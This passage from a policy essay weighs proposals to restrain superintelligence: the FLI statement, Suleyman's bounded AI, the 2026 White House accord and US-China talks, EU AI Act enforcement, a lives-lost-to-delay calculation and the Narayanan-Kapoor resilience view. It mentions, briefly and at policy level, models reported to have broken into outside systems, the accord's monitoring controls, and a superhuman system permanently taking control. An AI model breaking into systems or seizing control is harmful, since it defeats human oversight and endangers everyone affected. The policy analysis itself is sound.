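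Being narrow would not always be enough for a system to be regulated more lightly. Under the licensing scheme that Aguirre proposes for later, an expert virology system would probably go in a stricter tier even if it only answered questions about viruses.

### A conditional ban, and humanist superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, organised the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. People this different could agree partly because the statement is so brief. It includes no limit on computing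 power, no means of enforcement and no way to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed another kind of restraint in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and wanted AI that works on particular problems within limits and stays in the service of people. But he also wanted it to be superhuman. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone.

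A system that diagnoses better than any doctor and does nothing else would be narrowly superhuman, and most supporters of restraint would welcome it. The companion is harder to accept as a bounded system, because a useful companion has to help with whatever its owner brings up. Even Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, contains a general language model.

A company's promise about its own products doesn't bind its rivals, but it might affect the payoffs. If selling bounded products made holding back worth 1.5 more, a developer would get 4.5 instead of 3 when its rival held back, and 1.5 instead of 0 when its rival built. Holding back would then be the better choice in both cases, even without a treaty. Customers' demand for agents, however, raises the reward for building.

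### What the agreements of 2026 restrict

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

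The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines. By December 31, each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

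None of these commitments limits how capable, general or autonomous a system may be. A company could meet them all while training the largest model it can afford. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Amodei called the accord only "a start". It could become one, since verification would need outside auditors, among other things, and the text leaves room for later laws.

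Talks between the United States and China have done even less to restrict development. At their September summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through it, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

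In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase might cover a small drone strike that the second does not. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. The agreement limits AI's autonomy in one use, but does not limit its generality or intelligence. Bessent added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

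American limits on selling chips to China use the same supply-chain bottleneck that Aguirre would use, but they restrict only China. If they work, they slow China down without changing American companies' reasons to build.

### Does EU law favour general systems?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complained in March 2025 that, after heavy lobbying by the companies behind large models, the EU's AI Act restricted some specialised models more than general ones. They compared this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye surgeon.

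Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine the models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. Developers of the most advanced models, those that may pose systemic risks, have additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

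Most of the specialised systems in the complaint are ones the Act calls high-risk, and their developers now have more time to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026. Under the new schedule in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

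The complaint will regain some force when those dates arrive. A small program that ranks job applicants will then face the high-risk rules, while a far more capable general model will not face them just for being able to do the same job. But the Act bases these rules on intended use. A general system sold for ranking applicants is also high-risk, and an employer who uses an ordinary chatbot for that purpose can take on the provider's duties. The eye surgeon comparison is unfair because the Act regulates the task, whichever system performs it. The weakness of this approach is that managers may quietly use a chatbot for hiring without anyone declaring it.

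The Act also does not reward narrowness the way Aguirre's safe harbours would. He considers its enforcement against American firms weak, and points out that it exempts military AI and does not forbid developing superintelligence.

### Where support for a ban might come from

Aguirre thinks political will is the main thing missing, and expects it to come from either a lot of advocacy or a serious disaster. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested using accidents to win support for a ban. They worry that preventing small accidents could make the public complacent and a ban less likely.

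Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt this plan in *Automation and Its Discontents*. It is hard to justify letting people be seriously harmed for a ban that may never happen or may turn out to be unnecessary. Companies can also dismiss a small accident as a fault they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late. The White House accord is a fair test of the idea. It was voluntary, even though it followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, including models that broke into outside systems.

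Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, labour movements might unite behind a ban, joined by small businesses that feared for their survival. Gradual job losses would not have this effect, because people tend to blame themselves and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that opponents of advanced AI might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

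They themselves call this strategy ethically dubious. Mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments that refuse to cooperate, or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. The strategy might also fail if the public learned of it. It is also hard to reconcile with Aguirre's programme, which includes a basic income so that displaced workers do not suffer.

### What the world gives up by waiting

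Google DeepMind set out its hopes for general AI in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). It expects faster and more accurate diagnoses, teaching suited to each pupil, and small organisations able to tackle problems that only large, rich ones can tackle now. It also expects that systems able to plan and act by themselves will help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change.

Much of this is compatible with restraint. MAI-DxO already diagnoses difficult simulated cases without acting on its own, and a tutor does not need to be superhuman at most intellectual work. Drug discovery is a better argument against waiting, because more capable systems keep finding more medicines, and people die every year for lack of them.

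Aguirre replies that humanity can reverse a decision to wait but not a catastrophe. The deaths of patients during the wait are also irreversible, so the argument depends on how many lives are at stake on each side.

### Lives lost to delay against lives at risk

Let d be the number of lives that superhuman AI would save each year beyond those that people with bounded AI would save anyway. Let N be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and r the amount by which one more year of waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe. Another year of waiting saves more lives than it costs if

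r × N > d

Assume that about 60 million people die each year from all causes, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

| Share of deaths that superhuman AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Reduction in risk needed to justify one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
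| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Even if superhuman AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would prevent only 10% of deaths, a ten-year wait would lead to 60 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% over that time would save 80 million lives on average, while reducing it only to 9.5% would save 40 million.

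The required reduction would be ten times larger if the catastrophe killed one person in ten, and far smaller if we also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction. People disagree about both, but the answer usually depends mostly on r. The harm from delay is limited, because AI cannot prevent more deaths than occur, but nobody has measured r, which could plausibly be several percentage points a year, zero, or negative.

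It would be zero if nobody used the time well, or if rivals carried on building. If only careful developers pause, lives are lost to the delay and safety improves little, so the answer depends on whether the problem in the payoff table has a solution. It would be negative if the pause itself added danger. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that this could happen if a government banned the use of powerful AI but companies went on developing it. When the ban ended, much stronger systems would be released all at once, with no experience of the versions in between. They also fear that a ban led by labour movements might stall alignment research along with everything else.

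The benefit of waiting probably also shrinks with time. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year then cuts the risk by 2 percentage points and the second by 1.6. If each year of delay causes 6 million deaths, waiting is worthwhile for 15 years, after which another year would cause more deaths than it prevents. If each year causes 60 million deaths, waiting is worthwhile for only five years. On these assumptions, the calculation supports a long but temporary pause.

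Someone who thinks the danger is small will reach a different answer. If the whole risk were 0.5%, removing it would save 40 million lives on average. That would justify less than seven years of delay if 6 million lives were lost in each year of waiting.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this framing of the choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They think AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, as people develop applications and organisations learn to use them. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They agree with Aguirre that AI should be a tool that people control, but think this needs no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

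They prefer to aim for resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes fixing software flaws, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against dangerous biology, so that an attacker with a powerful model can do less harm. They argue that restrictions on who may have advanced AI are hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and costs fall. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model can affect everyone who depends on it. And a society that relied on keeping the technology scarce would have few defences when it spread anyway.

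They add that if AI does turn out to be normal, its likely harms would be familiar ones such as inequality, and drastic measures would make these much worse by concentrating power. Keep The Future Human shares the concern about concentrated power but expects superhuman AI itself to be the greater cause of it.

The essay's account of slow change has held up unevenly. AI's abilities have grown extremely fast since it appeared, but this doesn't contradict the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from their adoption. People have also taken up personal agents quickly, which fits the account less well, though signing up for an agent is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one.

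Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be sensible under Aguirre's plan too, since bounded AI can still help criminals and some developers may evade a limit on computing power. They disagree with Aguirre mainly about irrecoverable harms. Resilience depends on surviving failures and learning from them, as aviation has done. If a generally superhuman system could permanently take control the first time something went badly wrong, people would have no chance to apply what they learned. Narayanan and Kapoor think that scenario is too unlikely to build policy around, while Aguirre thinks it is the probable result of continuing on the current course.
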